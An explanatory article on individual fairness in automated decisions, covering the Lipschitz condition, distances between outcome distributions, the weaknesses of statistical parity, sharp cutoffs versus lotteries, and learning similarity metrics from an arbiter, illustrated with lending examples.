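# Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly, and whether different people must be treated differently

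## Background: classifiers, chances and distances between people

Individual fairness is a definition of fair treatment for automated decisions. It requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar chances of each outcome. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, in print 2012). The definition limits how differently a system may treat any two people, based on a measure of how different they are for a particular decision (the technical name for the limit is a Lipschitz condition). Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, asked whether this limit is enough, or whether fairness also requires a system to treat dissimilar people dissimilarly.

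Both the proposal and the question rely on a few ideas from probability and geometry. The example of a lender deciding on loan applications can illustrate all of them.

### Outcomes and classifiers

An outcome is what a person receives from a decision. In the simplest case, the lender has two outcomes, a loan (coded 1) and a refusal (coded 0). A more realistic lender might have three: a loan at the standard rate, a loan at a higher rate, and a refusal.

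A classifier is a rule that assigns each applicant an outcome, usually based on a prediction. A lender cannot know who will repay, so it considers what it can observe, such as credit history and income, and how people with similar records have behaved. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on fairness and machine learning, describes the usual next step, which is to condense the evidence into a single risk score and apply a threshold. If a default costs the lender as much as turning away a good customer, the best threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. If a default costs more, the threshold is higher.

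According to de Raaij (2026), in the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the FICO credit score, widely used in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly set the cutoff for prime-rate loans at 620, which corresponds to a default rate of 18%. Such a rule is deterministic, meaning that the same file always produces the same answer. Under such a rule, an applicant with 621 points is certain to get the loan and one with 619 is certain not to.

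A randomised classifier gives each person a probability distribution over the outcomes and then draws the outcome from it. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Suppose the lender replaces its cutoff with a chance of a loan that rises by one percentage point per point, from 0% at 570 points to 100% at 670. The applicant with 619 points now has a 49% chance and the applicant with 621 has a 51% chance. Randomising is attractive because a cutoff, wherever it falls, separates people who barely differ. Dwork and colleagues use randomised classifiers throughout and give fairness as their reason.

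Drawing lots may seem odd for loans, but it seems less odd for advertising, the setting that prompted their paper. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tracking network, x+1, sorted website visitors into 66 groups by characteristics such as income and shopping habits, and that the lender Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show new visitors. Few people would mind seeing different cards on different days, but they might mind a good deal if people like them never saw the better one.

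A classifier with only two possible outcomes is binary, and a single probability is enough to describe each person's distribution over them. For example, an applicant with a 70% chance of a loan has a 30% chance of a refusal. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, and Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, both represent each person's treatment as a number *p* from 0 to 1, the probability of the outcome coded 1.

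### How far apart two treatments are

Judging whether two people receive similar chances requires a measure of the gap between two distributions. The usual choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome.

Say that Alma has a 0.7 chance of a loan and Bruno a 0.4 chance. The distance between their treatments is

½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

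The sum is halved because any probability lost by one outcome is gained by another, so the sum counts every shift twice. With two outcomes, the distance is the difference between the two values of *p*. A distance of 0 means that the two people have identical chances, and a distance of 1 means that they have no possible outcome in common. The applicants with 619 and 621 points are 1 apart under the 620 cutoff and 0.02 apart under the sloped rule. A deterministic classifier can only produce distances of 0 or 1.

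With three outcomes the arithmetic is the same:

| Outcome | Alma | Bruno | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at the standard rate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loan at the higher rate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.6, and half of that is 0.3.

The number is the largest gap in probability that any event can show between the two people, where an event may be one outcome or several together (Valiant and Wootters, 2025, *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, Stanford lecture notes). For Alma and Bruno, that event is "gets the standard rate", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The event "gets a loan" shows a smaller gap, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. How unequal the treatment looks therefore depends on how finely the outcomes are listed. If the lender recorded only loans and refusals, the same two treatments would be 0.2 apart instead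 of 0.3.

The distance can also be read as the smallest possible chance that two people get different outcomes, given each person's own chances (Valiant and Wootters). In the case with two outcomes, the lender could decide both applications with one random number between 0 and 1. Alma gets her loan if the number is below 0.7, and Bruno gets his if it is below 0.4. They get different decisions only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. No other way of linking the two decisions would make them differ less often.

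### How far apart two people are

The other distance is between the applicants themselves. A metric is a function that assigns a number *d*(*x*, *y*) to each pair *x* and *y*. The number is never negative, it is 0 between a person and themselves, and it is the same in both directions. A metric in the full sense also obeys the triangle inequality: the direct distance from *x* to *z* is never longer than a detour through *y*, or

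*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*).

As a crude example, suppose the lender measures the distance between two applicants as the difference between their credit scores divided by 550, the length of the scale. Alma has 740 points, Bruno 630 and a third applicant, Clara, 520. Bruno is 0.2 from both Alma and Clara. Alma and Clara are 0.4 apart, the same as the route through Bruno, because all three lie on one line. If the measure also includes income or employment, people need not lie on a line, and the direct route can be shorter than the route through a third person, but never longer. A panel of loan officers would violate the triangle inequality if it put Alma within 0.1 of Bruno and Bruno within 0.1 of Clara, but Alma and Clara 0.5 apart.

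Dwork and colleagues use the term "metric", but they explain in a footnote that the distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality, although some of their theorems assume that it does. They also allow two different people to be at distance 0, which ordinary geometry forbids for two different points. This is sensible for a lender, because distance 0 means that nothing relevant to the loan distinguishes the two people.

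A similarity metric counts only the differences relevant to one task, so two people whom a lender should regard as similar may be far apart as candidates for a nursing post. The metric also has no direction. A lender who knows that Alma and Bruno are 0.2 apart still does not know which of them is the better risk.

### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

Most formal definitions of fairness don't use distances between people. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2020) sort the definitions into two families. Statistical or group definitions require some statistic to be roughly equal across a small number of protected groups, defined by race or sex, for instance. Individual definitions set constraints on specific pairs of people.

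The simplest group definition of fairness is statistical parity, under which two groups receive each outcome at the same rate. If 100 loan applicants belong to a minority and 900 do not, a lender satisfies it by approving 60 minority applicants and 540 others, which is 60% of each group. The minority then makes up a tenth of both the applicants and the borrowers, so knowing that an applicant received a loan gives no information about which group they belong to.

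Anyone with the records can check parity, and nobody has to agree on a metric first. Parity also helps where deleting race or sex from the file fails. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such trace reveals little, but a browsing history contains a great many, and a classifier can use them to reconstruct what the lender deleted. Because parity is a rule about rates, it detects the resulting disparity however the classifier produced it.

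Parity gives a particular applicant a much weaker guarantee. Chouldechova and Roth describe its guarantees as applying to "average" members of a group. Ilvento writes that people who fare badly under a group definition of fairness can be sure only that someone in another group also fared badly, or that someone in their own group did well.

The two kinds of fairness can also seem to conflict. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who is then denied an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns thinks the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, and that the apparent conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, without enough thought about where the unfairness in a given setting comes from. He may well be right, but even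 without a conflict, there is a case against relying on parity alone if people can be treated unfairly while parity holds.

Such situations are easy to construct. De Raaij's example with eight people translates directly into loans. Each of two groups contains two applicants who would repay and two who would default. In one group, the lender approves only the two who would repay. In the other, it approves only the two who would default. Half of each group gets a loan, so parity holds exactly.

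### Three cases against statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues gave three cases of their own and described more fully how a lender or employer might arrive at them.

An organisation can suffer **reduced utility**, without any ill will, when it ignores group membership and the same fact means different things in two groups. Suppose custom in one group steers the most talented students into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but doesn't know about the custom, selects for economics. It may take the same share from both groups and still choose the less talented people from the first. Lending could go wrong in the same way if careful households in one community avoid credit cards, while careful households elsewhere use them and pay them off. A lender that favours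 long card histories, and approves equal shares of both groups, would then pick the good borrowers elsewhere and the poor ones in that community.

**The self-fulfilling prophecy.** A malicious lender approves the required share of minority applicants but deliberately picks those least likely to repay. When they default, the lender cites their record to argue that lending to the minority is a waste of money. Dwork and colleagues concede that this strategy is senseless, but they point out that parity does not rule it out. In a milder version, the lender picks minority applicants at random instead of on merit and builds up the same bad record by accident. Citing a private communication from Tal Zarsky, they also report that something similar apparently happens in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the strongest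 ones.

**Subset targeting.** Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. An advertiser can show a credit card advertisement to 20 out of 100 people in each of two groups, but choose the people most likely to want the card in the first group and those least likely to want it in the second. If 15 people in the first group click and one in the second does, 15 of the 16 clicks come from the first group, so a click reveals group membership almost as well as a direct question would. An advertiser can also target a smaller group inside a protected one. Dwork and colleagues imagine a rule that enforces parity for people with HIV, and an advertiser who wants to find those with AIDS. The advertiser can meet the rule by showing the advertisement less often to people who have HIV but not AIDS, and still reach nearly everyone it wants to reach.

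Apart from the remark about interviews, these examples are thought experiments, and the paper doesn't estimate how often anything like them occurs. This limits what they prove only slightly, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that parity is sufficient for fairness. Dwork and colleagues are sympathetic to parity as one requirement among several, and they devote a section to achieving it while disturbing the treatment of similar individuals as little as possible.

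The victims in these stories have the same kind of complaint. A creditworthy minority applicant whom the lender passed over can point to an equally creditworthy applicant from the other group who got the loan. The complaint is about what two individuals received, which a comparison of group rates doesn't show.

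## The Lipschitz condition: a limit on how differently two people may be treated

Dwork and colleagues meet this complaint with a single inequality that has to hold for every pair of people. Write *Mx* for the distribution over outcomes that a classifier *M* gives to person *x*, and *D* for a measure of distance between two distributions. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every *x* and *y*,

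*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Under the Lipschitz condition, the gap between two people's chances may be no larger than the gap between the people themselves. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician who studied functions with a limit on their steepness. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still calls the condition the canonical formulation of individual fairness.

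Alma, Bruno and Clara have the same credit scores as before (740, 630 and 520), and the metric is unchanged. Suppose their chances of a loan are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.25.

| Pair | Distance between the people | Distance between their chances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma and Bruno | 0.2 | 0.3 | fails |
| Bruno and Clara | 0.2 | 0.15 | passes |
| Alma and Clara | 0.4 | 0.45 | fails |

The classifier fails if even one pair fails. The lender can fix this pair by lowering Alma's chance to 0.6. It could instead raise Bruno's to 0.5, but his chance would then be 0.25 above Clara's, so hers would have to rise to at least 0.3.

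The result also depends on the scale of the metric. With this metric, the sloped rule described earlier fails badly, because one point of score changes the chance of a loan by 0.01 but counts as a distance of only 1/550, or about 0.002. If the metric instead divided score differences by 100, and counted any difference over 100 points as a distance of 1, the same rule would barely pass.

### A second way to compare chances

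Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a metric distance of 1 or more places no limit on how differently two people may be treated. Whoever sets the metric therefore has to scale it so that very similar people are close to 0 apart and very different people are close to 1. Many natural measures of difference, such as the gap in income or in the number of late payments, have no upper limit. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this need for scaling is a weakness of total variation distance.

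For such metrics the paper offers the relative ℓ∞ metric, or log-ratio distance. For each outcome, divide the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller. Then take the logarithm of the largest ratio:

*D*∞(*P*, *Q*) = max over outcomes *o* of log max{*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*), *Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*)}.

If Alma has a 0.7 chance of a loan and Bruno 0.4, the ratio of their chances is 1.75 for the loan and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the refusal. The distance between their treatments is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, about 0.69. Under this measure, the Lipschitz condition means that no outcome may be more than *e*^*d*(*x*, *y*) times as likely for one person as for the other. This factor is about 1.1 when *d*(*x*, *y*) is 0.1, and about 148 when it is 5. The limit loosens gradually as people get further apart, so the metric needs no maximum value.

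The log-ratio distance is never smaller than total variation, so a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with it also satisfies the condition with total variation for the same metric. The log-ratio distance is much stricter about rare outcomes. If one person has a 1% chance of a special rate and another has a 0.1% chance, they are 0.009 apart in total variation, but their log-ratio distance is at least 2.3. If one person has no chance of an outcome that another might receive, the log-ratio distance is infinite, and the pair violates the condition no matter how different the two people are.

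### Choosing among the classifiers that pass

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given metric. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues have the decision-maker specify a loss *L*(*x*, *o*) for giving outcome *o* to person *x*. They then look for the classifier that satisfies the condition with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the people and the random draw of outcomes.

Say the lender expects to earn $300 on a loan to Alma, lose $100 on a loan to Bruno and lose $400 on a loan to Clara. With no condition to meet, it would lend to Alma alone. Under the condition, it has to choose chances *a*, *b* and *c* that make

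300*a* − 100*b* − 400*c*

as large as possible, while keeping *a* within 0.2 of *b*, *b* within 0.2 of *c*, and *a* within 0.4 of *c*. The best choice is 0.4 for Alma, 0.2 for Bruno and 0 for Clara, with an expected profit of $100. Bruno gets a chance even though the lender expects to lose money on him. If he had none, Alma's chance could not go above 0.2, and the profit would drop to $60.

This is a linear program because the objective and the limits only add up the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. A limit such as |*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.2 is the same as the two linear limits *a* − *b* ≤ 0.2 and *b* − *a* ≤ 0.2. The log-ratio version is linear too, because *e*^*d*(*x*, *y*) is a fixed number for each pair. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but this one gets large because it has limits for every pair of people, and a population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs.

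The program always has a solution, because a constant classifier gives everyone the same distribution, so the distance between any two people's distributions is 0. The lender could refuse all three applicants and earn nothing, or approve all three and lose $200. It treats Alma and Clara differently only because it has its own interest in doing so. Every difference in treatment comes from the loss function, and the metric only limits its size.

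But even an extreme loss function can't produce a larger gap than the metric allows. The malicious lender who picks the minority applicants least likely to repay would have to pass over creditworthy ones. It can't do that while approving equally creditworthy majority applicants if the metric places the two sets of applicants close together.

### Later decisions, and the link to privacy

In the advertising case, only the tracking network's sorting of visitors has to satisfy the condition, not Capital One's later choice of a card for each group. Dwork and colleagues point out that if a classifier satisfies it, so does the combination of that classifier with any later rule that acts on its outcomes, even a random one. This holds for both distances. Because the later rule depends only on the outcome, it can combine outcomes or add randomness, but it cannot distinguish between two people who received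 the same one. For instance, merging the lender's two kinds of loan brought Alma's and Bruno's treatment closer together.

The guarantee doesn't cover a card company that adds its own information about the visitor. It also fails when several classifiers compete, as Dwork and Ilvento proved. Suppose a job advertiser and a seller of household goods want the same slot on a page, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Two visitors are equally suited to the job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The seller bids for the first visitor with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2, which its own metric allows. The first visitor then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The page therefore violates the Lipschitz condition for the job, even though each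 advertiser satisfies the condition for its own task. One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier.

The Lipschitz condition also generalises differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. In differential privacy, databases take the place of people, and published answers take the place of outcomes. The distance between two databases is a small number ε times the number of records in which they differ. With the log-ratio distance, the Lipschitz condition is then exactly ε-differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε.

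Dwork and colleagues used the link to borrow techniques from privacy research and to study how much fairness increases a classifier's loss. They proved that, for some metrics, the loss under any classifier that satisfies the log-ratio version grows at least in proportion to the metric's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways people can differ.

### From pairs to groups

Limiting how differently two people may be treated also limits the gap between groups, and Dwork and colleagues worked out by how much. We can picture each group as a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its members. The Earthmover distance between the groups is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where the work of moving earth from one person to another is its weight times the distance between the two people.

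For example, suppose half the applicants in one group have 520 points and half have 630, while a second group is split evenly between 630 and 740. Moving each half of the first group up by 110 points gives a total of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. No other plan gives a smaller total, so the Earthmover distance is 0.2. The theorem is that, with total variation, this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that any Lipschitz classifier can produce, provided that the metric obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1. The rates here can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points. A lender reaches that gap by approving applicants at the three scores with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.1 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

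Any plan for moving the earth pairs shares of one group with shares of the other. Within each pairing, the treatments differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the group averages differ by no more than the average distance across the pairings, weighted by the size of the shares. Some classifier reaches the limit because, by duality in linear programming, the largest possible bias equals the smallest average distance that any plan can achieve. For the log-ratio distance, the paper proves only the upper limit and leaves the exact answer open.

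Two groups with the same spread of credit scores are at Earthmover distance 0, so the condition guarantees them statistical parity. When the spreads differ a lot, it guarantees very little. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a population that the metric divides into two clusters, one with lower credit scores and one with higher. People are very close to others in their own cluster and very far from those in the other. With 1,000 people, their proportions are as follows:

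| | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 |
| Majority | 90 | 810 |

The lender advertises a loan on good terms to the higher cluster and on worse terms to the lower one. The condition allows this, and it seems fair that people better able to repay see a better offer. But 90% of the minority see the worse terms, compared with 10% of the majority. A hostile lender could replace the advertisement shown to the lower cluster with an openly insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority and keep most of the majority.

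If the lender must also satisfy parity, it ends up with a constant classifier or something close to one. For the minority to get the good terms as often as the majority, its low scorers would need nearly the same treatment as the majority's high scorers. The majority's low scorers are very similar to the minority's, so they would need that treatment too.

### Affirmative action

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues keep parity but apply the Lipschitz condition only to pairs within the same group. They first match each minority member with members of the majority, with a probability for each match. The matching spreads the minority evenly over the majority, gives similar minority members similar matches, and keeps the total distance between matched people as small as possible. They then run the fairness linear program on the majority alone, with a loss function that also includes losses for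 the minority members matched to each person. Each minority member receives the treatment of their match.

In the population of 1,000, the minority's ten high scorers are matched with high scorers. The other 90 are matched across the rest of the majority, so each has a 1/9 chance of a low-scoring match and an 8/9 chance of a high-scoring one. If the lender still shows each cluster of the majority its own advertisement, 90% of each group now sees the good terms. However, a low scorer from the minority has an 8/9 chance of seeing them, while an almost identical low scorer from the majority never does. The paper proves that the average violation of the condition across the minority is no greater than the average distance between people and their matches. Here that distance is about 0.8, so the guarantee is weak.

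Whether this is unfair depends on how far one trusts the metric to compare people across groups. Dwork and colleagues note that distances between members of different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group. They also describe a view behind some affirmative action, that the metric misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, it makes more sense to correct the metric so that the strongest members of the two groups count as similar.

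Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, proved under mild assumptions that when a model's predictions lack parity, the most accurate way to adjust them to achieve parity breaks the Lipschitz condition. The adjustment gives different results to people from different groups who have the same qualifications. The distance between these people is 0, so the condition requires that they get the same result. A looser rule requires only that people within a set distance of each other get results within a set range. If that range is wide enough, the rule allows at least part of the adjustment.

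### A version for groups alone

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, proposes applying the idea to groups instead of individuals. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, such as the rates at which their members default. If 18% of one group and 10% of another default, the average predicted risks must be 8 percentage points apart.

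Eva splits base rate tracking into two requirements. The first is that the difference in scores be no greater than the difference in base rates, which is the group counterpart of the Lipschitz condition. The second is that it be no smaller, so groups with different base rates must receive different scores. A lender who predicted a 14% risk for everyone would satisfy the first requirement but fail the second. Eva finds the second at least as compelling as the first. He writes that it would be plainly unfair to predict similar rates of reoffending for men and women if women reoffend much less.

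Most of his argument uses only the first half. Its advantage is that it relies on base rates, which are facts about groups, rather than on distances between individuals, which depend on someone's judgement of which differences matter. Its drawback is that averages don't show how individuals within a group are treated. If a lender swaps the risk scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva concedes that the first half cannot easily detect this, but replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps, and that a swap within a group is not necessarily an injustice to the group. That may be right about groups, but it does not answer the well-qualified applicant's complaint that she was given someone else's score, which is the kind of complaint individual fairness was meant to address.

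### Sharp cutoffs

A cutoff, one of the most common decision rules, fails the Lipschitz condition. With a cutoff of 620, applicants who score 619 and 621 are only about 0.004 apart on the similarity measure, but their treatment differs by 1 because one is accepted and the other rejected.

Such rules are widely used. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, required a credit score of at least 620 for loans that went through its automated system, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the company now uses its own assessment of credit risk, which also has a minimum threshold.

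Moving the line rarely makes a rule satisfy the condition. If people's records can vary continuously, there are near-identical people on either side of any line. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that in this case no deterministic classifier that distinguishes between people at all can satisfy the condition, even if the metric is multiplied by a large constant. Real populations do have gaps, and *Random-Access Ranked Retrieval and Similarity Search* (2025) recommends putting the line in a wide one, as teachers do when they look for a natural break between A and B grades. Near-identical people then fall on the same side, but the rule fully satisfies the condition only if everyone above the line is at a distance of at least 1 from everyone below it.

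In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) describe an Ohio risk assessment tool that adds a point for defendants who have moved home in the past six months. If two neighbours have the same history but one moved in a month later, the later arrival can score 3 points and the other 2. The later arrival then counts as medium risk and the other as low risk, which may decide who goes home before trial. Bambauer and her colleagues advise designers to look for such jumps, question them, and remove those that come from an inaccurate model. But some jumps reflect real differences in risk, and smoothing those out can make predictions less accurate and create new unfairness.

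Cutoffs also make good use of scarce places. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, acknowledge that ranking people by their chance of benefiting and giving the places to those at the top produces the largest expected benefit. A lottery gives up some of that benefit, and it may also be unfair. Jain and colleagues adapt an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker: if one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a draw. Wu and colleagues add that a random rule may treat the same person differently on different occasions.

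Hooker's objection is about people who are far apart, though, and a lottery can leave them out. For people who are close together, Jain and colleagues cite another philosopher, John Broome, who argued that if people with equal claims deserve equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all. Jain and colleagues therefore propose drawing lots only near the threshold. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with enough places on assistance programmes for a quarter of the people. Half of the places went to those with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the rest were allocated by a weighted lottery among people around the threshold. Compared with a strict cutoff, the benefit fell by only 0.8%.

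Their scheme replaces one jump from 0 to 1 with two jumps of about a half, because the draw has twice as many people as places. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found the same problem in lotteries for research grants, where funders often accept the best proposals, reject the worst and give all the others an equal chance. In one of their examples, one extra point from a reviewer raises a proposal's chance from 0 to one in three. In real data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. Other funders draw lots among all proposals above a minimum quality, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a clearly weaker proposal can then win over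 a stronger one.

Goldberg and colleagues propose a chance of selection that rises in a straight line, without jumps, from 0 at a lower threshold to 1 at an upper one, much like the sloped lending rule. They cite a 2023 proof by Bairaktari and others that rules of this shape select as well as any individually fair rule can. A gentler slope treats close candidates more alike but gives more places to weaker ones, and with a completely flat one, the reviews have no effect.

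Instead of drawing lots for each applicant, a lender can pick one random cutoff for everyone, which Wu and colleagues showed preserves the Lipschitz condition. If the lender picks a cutoff between 570 and 670 at random each morning, each applicant's chance of a loan is the same as under the sloped rule, and nobody loses out to an applicant with a lower score on the same day. Applicants with 619 and 621 points get different answers only when the cutoff falls between them, on 2% of days. The condition allows this because it limits only the difference in their chances before the draw. The number of loans may also vary more from day to day than with separate draws.

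### An upper limit without a direction

The inequality permits a large difference in treatment when the distance between two people is large, but a difference of 0 is always acceptable too. Critics regard this as too weak. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), which applies the condition to multiple-choice medical questions, adds that "dissimilar pairs shall receive different predictions", which the inequality does not require.

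Like the metric, the inequality has no direction. The lender's most profitable rule gave Alma a 0.4 chance of a loan, Bruno 0.2 and Clara 0. The reverse rule, which gives Alma 0, Bruno 0.2 and Clara 0.4, also satisfies the inequality, because the difference between each pair is the same. Dwork and colleagues intended this. They describe two advertisers who use the same metric of creditworthiness, one looking for people with good credit and the other for people with poor credit, and their definition allows both.

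## The similarity metric: who decides which people are alike

Two advertisers with opposite aims can share a metric because neither of them chooses it. Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on the good faith of the organisation making the decisions. They expected that the metric would usually be imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. It should also be public so that people can dispute and refine it. Ideally it reflects how similar people truly are for the task at hand. Where nobody knows that, it should be the best approximation society can agree on.

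In "Fairness Through Awareness", Dwork and her colleagues admitted that justifying access to a similarity metric was one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They noted that rough metrics already exist, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admissions. Some colleges adjust theirs by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. But these metrics reduce each person to one number. If several attributes count separately, somebody has to decide how much each one matters.

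The lack of a metric is still the main obstacle to using the definition. The Lipschitz condition uses the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) to limit how differently two people may be treated, so it cannot be applied without a distance for every pair. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that this has prevented wide adoption, even in personalised medicine, where adjusting a diagnosis to equalise group rates would make little sense.

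People also disagree about what the distances should be. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes similarity as an "essentially contested construct", a concept with several competing interpretations. It objects that the appeal to society's agreement understates this disagreement.

An experiment on criminal risk scores illustrates the disagreement. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people in the United States 14 pairs of Maryland defendants. The two defendants in each pair had very similar criminal records, but a model had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants saw only the records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. In every version, participants judged the difference fair in 54% to 58% of their answers, and the versions did not differ significantly.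 Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. Since the answers were so similar across versions, this conclusion rests largely on legal arguments and on optional comments, only 13 of which mentioned race.

### Learning distances from an arbiter

Ilvento starts from the idea that people can often recognise fairness in a particular case without being able to write down a rule for it. Her method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who has no explicit biases and knows the field well. The arbiter answers triplet queries, about whether person *a* is closer to *b* or to *c*, and numerical queries, about the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects numerical queries to be much harder, because few people are used to putting numbers on similarity and each new number has to be consistent with the earlier ones, so she uses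 as few as possible.

She also doesn't try to recover every distance exactly. The Lipschitz condition only sets an upper limit on differences in treatment, so understating a distance is safe, but overstating it can allow too large a difference. Suppose the true distance between Alma and Bruno is 0.2. If the lender believes it is 0.1 and keeps their chances of a loan within 0.1 of each other, those chances are also within 0.2. If the lender believes it is 0.3, it may give Alma a 0.7 chance and Bruno 0.4, a difference of 0.3 when the true limit is 0.2. An estimate that never overstates a distance by more than a small allowed error α is called a submetric.

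One way to get a submetric is to choose a single person *r*, the representative, and compare how far everyone else is from *r*:

*d*ᵣ(*x*, *y*) = |*d*(*r*, *x*) − *d*(*r*, *y*)|.

By the triangle inequality, *d*(*r*, *x*) ≤ *d*(*r*, *y*) + *d*(*x*, *y*), so the difference *d*(*r*, *x*) − *d*(*r*, *y*) is never larger than *d*(*x*, *y*). The same holds with *x* and *y* swapped. The method therefore works only if the metric obeys the triangle inequality.

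The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort everyone by distance from *r*, using triplet queries. To place a new person, the arbiter says whether *r* is closer to them or to the person in the middle of the list so far. The search continues in the correct half of the list until it reaches the right place.
2. Ask for the numerical distance from *r* to the first and last people on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half.
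3. When the numbers at the two ends of a stretch differ by α or less, record the smaller one for everybody in it.
4. Take the distance between any two people to be the difference between their recorded numbers.

The rounding in step 3 can overstate a distance by at most α. Subtracting α from every result, with a minimum of 0, removes the overstatement.

For *N* people, the number of triplet queries grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, and the number of numerical queries grows in proportion to log *N* or 1/α, whichever is larger. With 1,000 people and an α of 0.1, the arbiter answers just under 9,000 triplet queries and fewer than 150 numerical ones. If the distances from *r* are evenly spread, about 30 numerical queries are enough. Asking for all the distances from *r* directly would take 999 numerical queries.

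Ilvento also describes a relaxed version, in which the arbiter may say a comparison is too close to judge and may give slightly inaccurate numbers. The number of numerical queries then no longer grows with the population, but the submetric has larger errors.

### A worked example with five people

Alma, Bruno and Clara are as far apart as before. Two more applicants, Dario and Elena, have credit scores like Bruno's but less steady incomes, and Elena's is the least steady. The second column of the table gives the distances the arbiter has in mind.

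| Pair | Arbiter's distance | Bruno as representative | Bruno and Alma as representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma and Bruno | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alma and Clara | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Alma and Dario | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Alma and Elena | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bruno and Clara | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bruno and Dario | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bruno and Elena | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clara and Dario | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
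| Clara and Elena | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dario and Elena | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With Bruno as the representative, at most five triplet queries rank the others from nearest to him to farthest: Dario, then Alma and Clara, then Elena. With so few people, the lender may as well ask for all four distances, which are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences between these distances fill the rest of the third column.

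Alma and Clara are 0.4 apart, but the submetric puts them at distance 0 because both are 0.2 from Bruno. Their distances from him can't show whether they are alike or on opposite sides of him. The submetric assigns distance 0 to any two people who are equally far from the representative, even if they are twice that distance apart.

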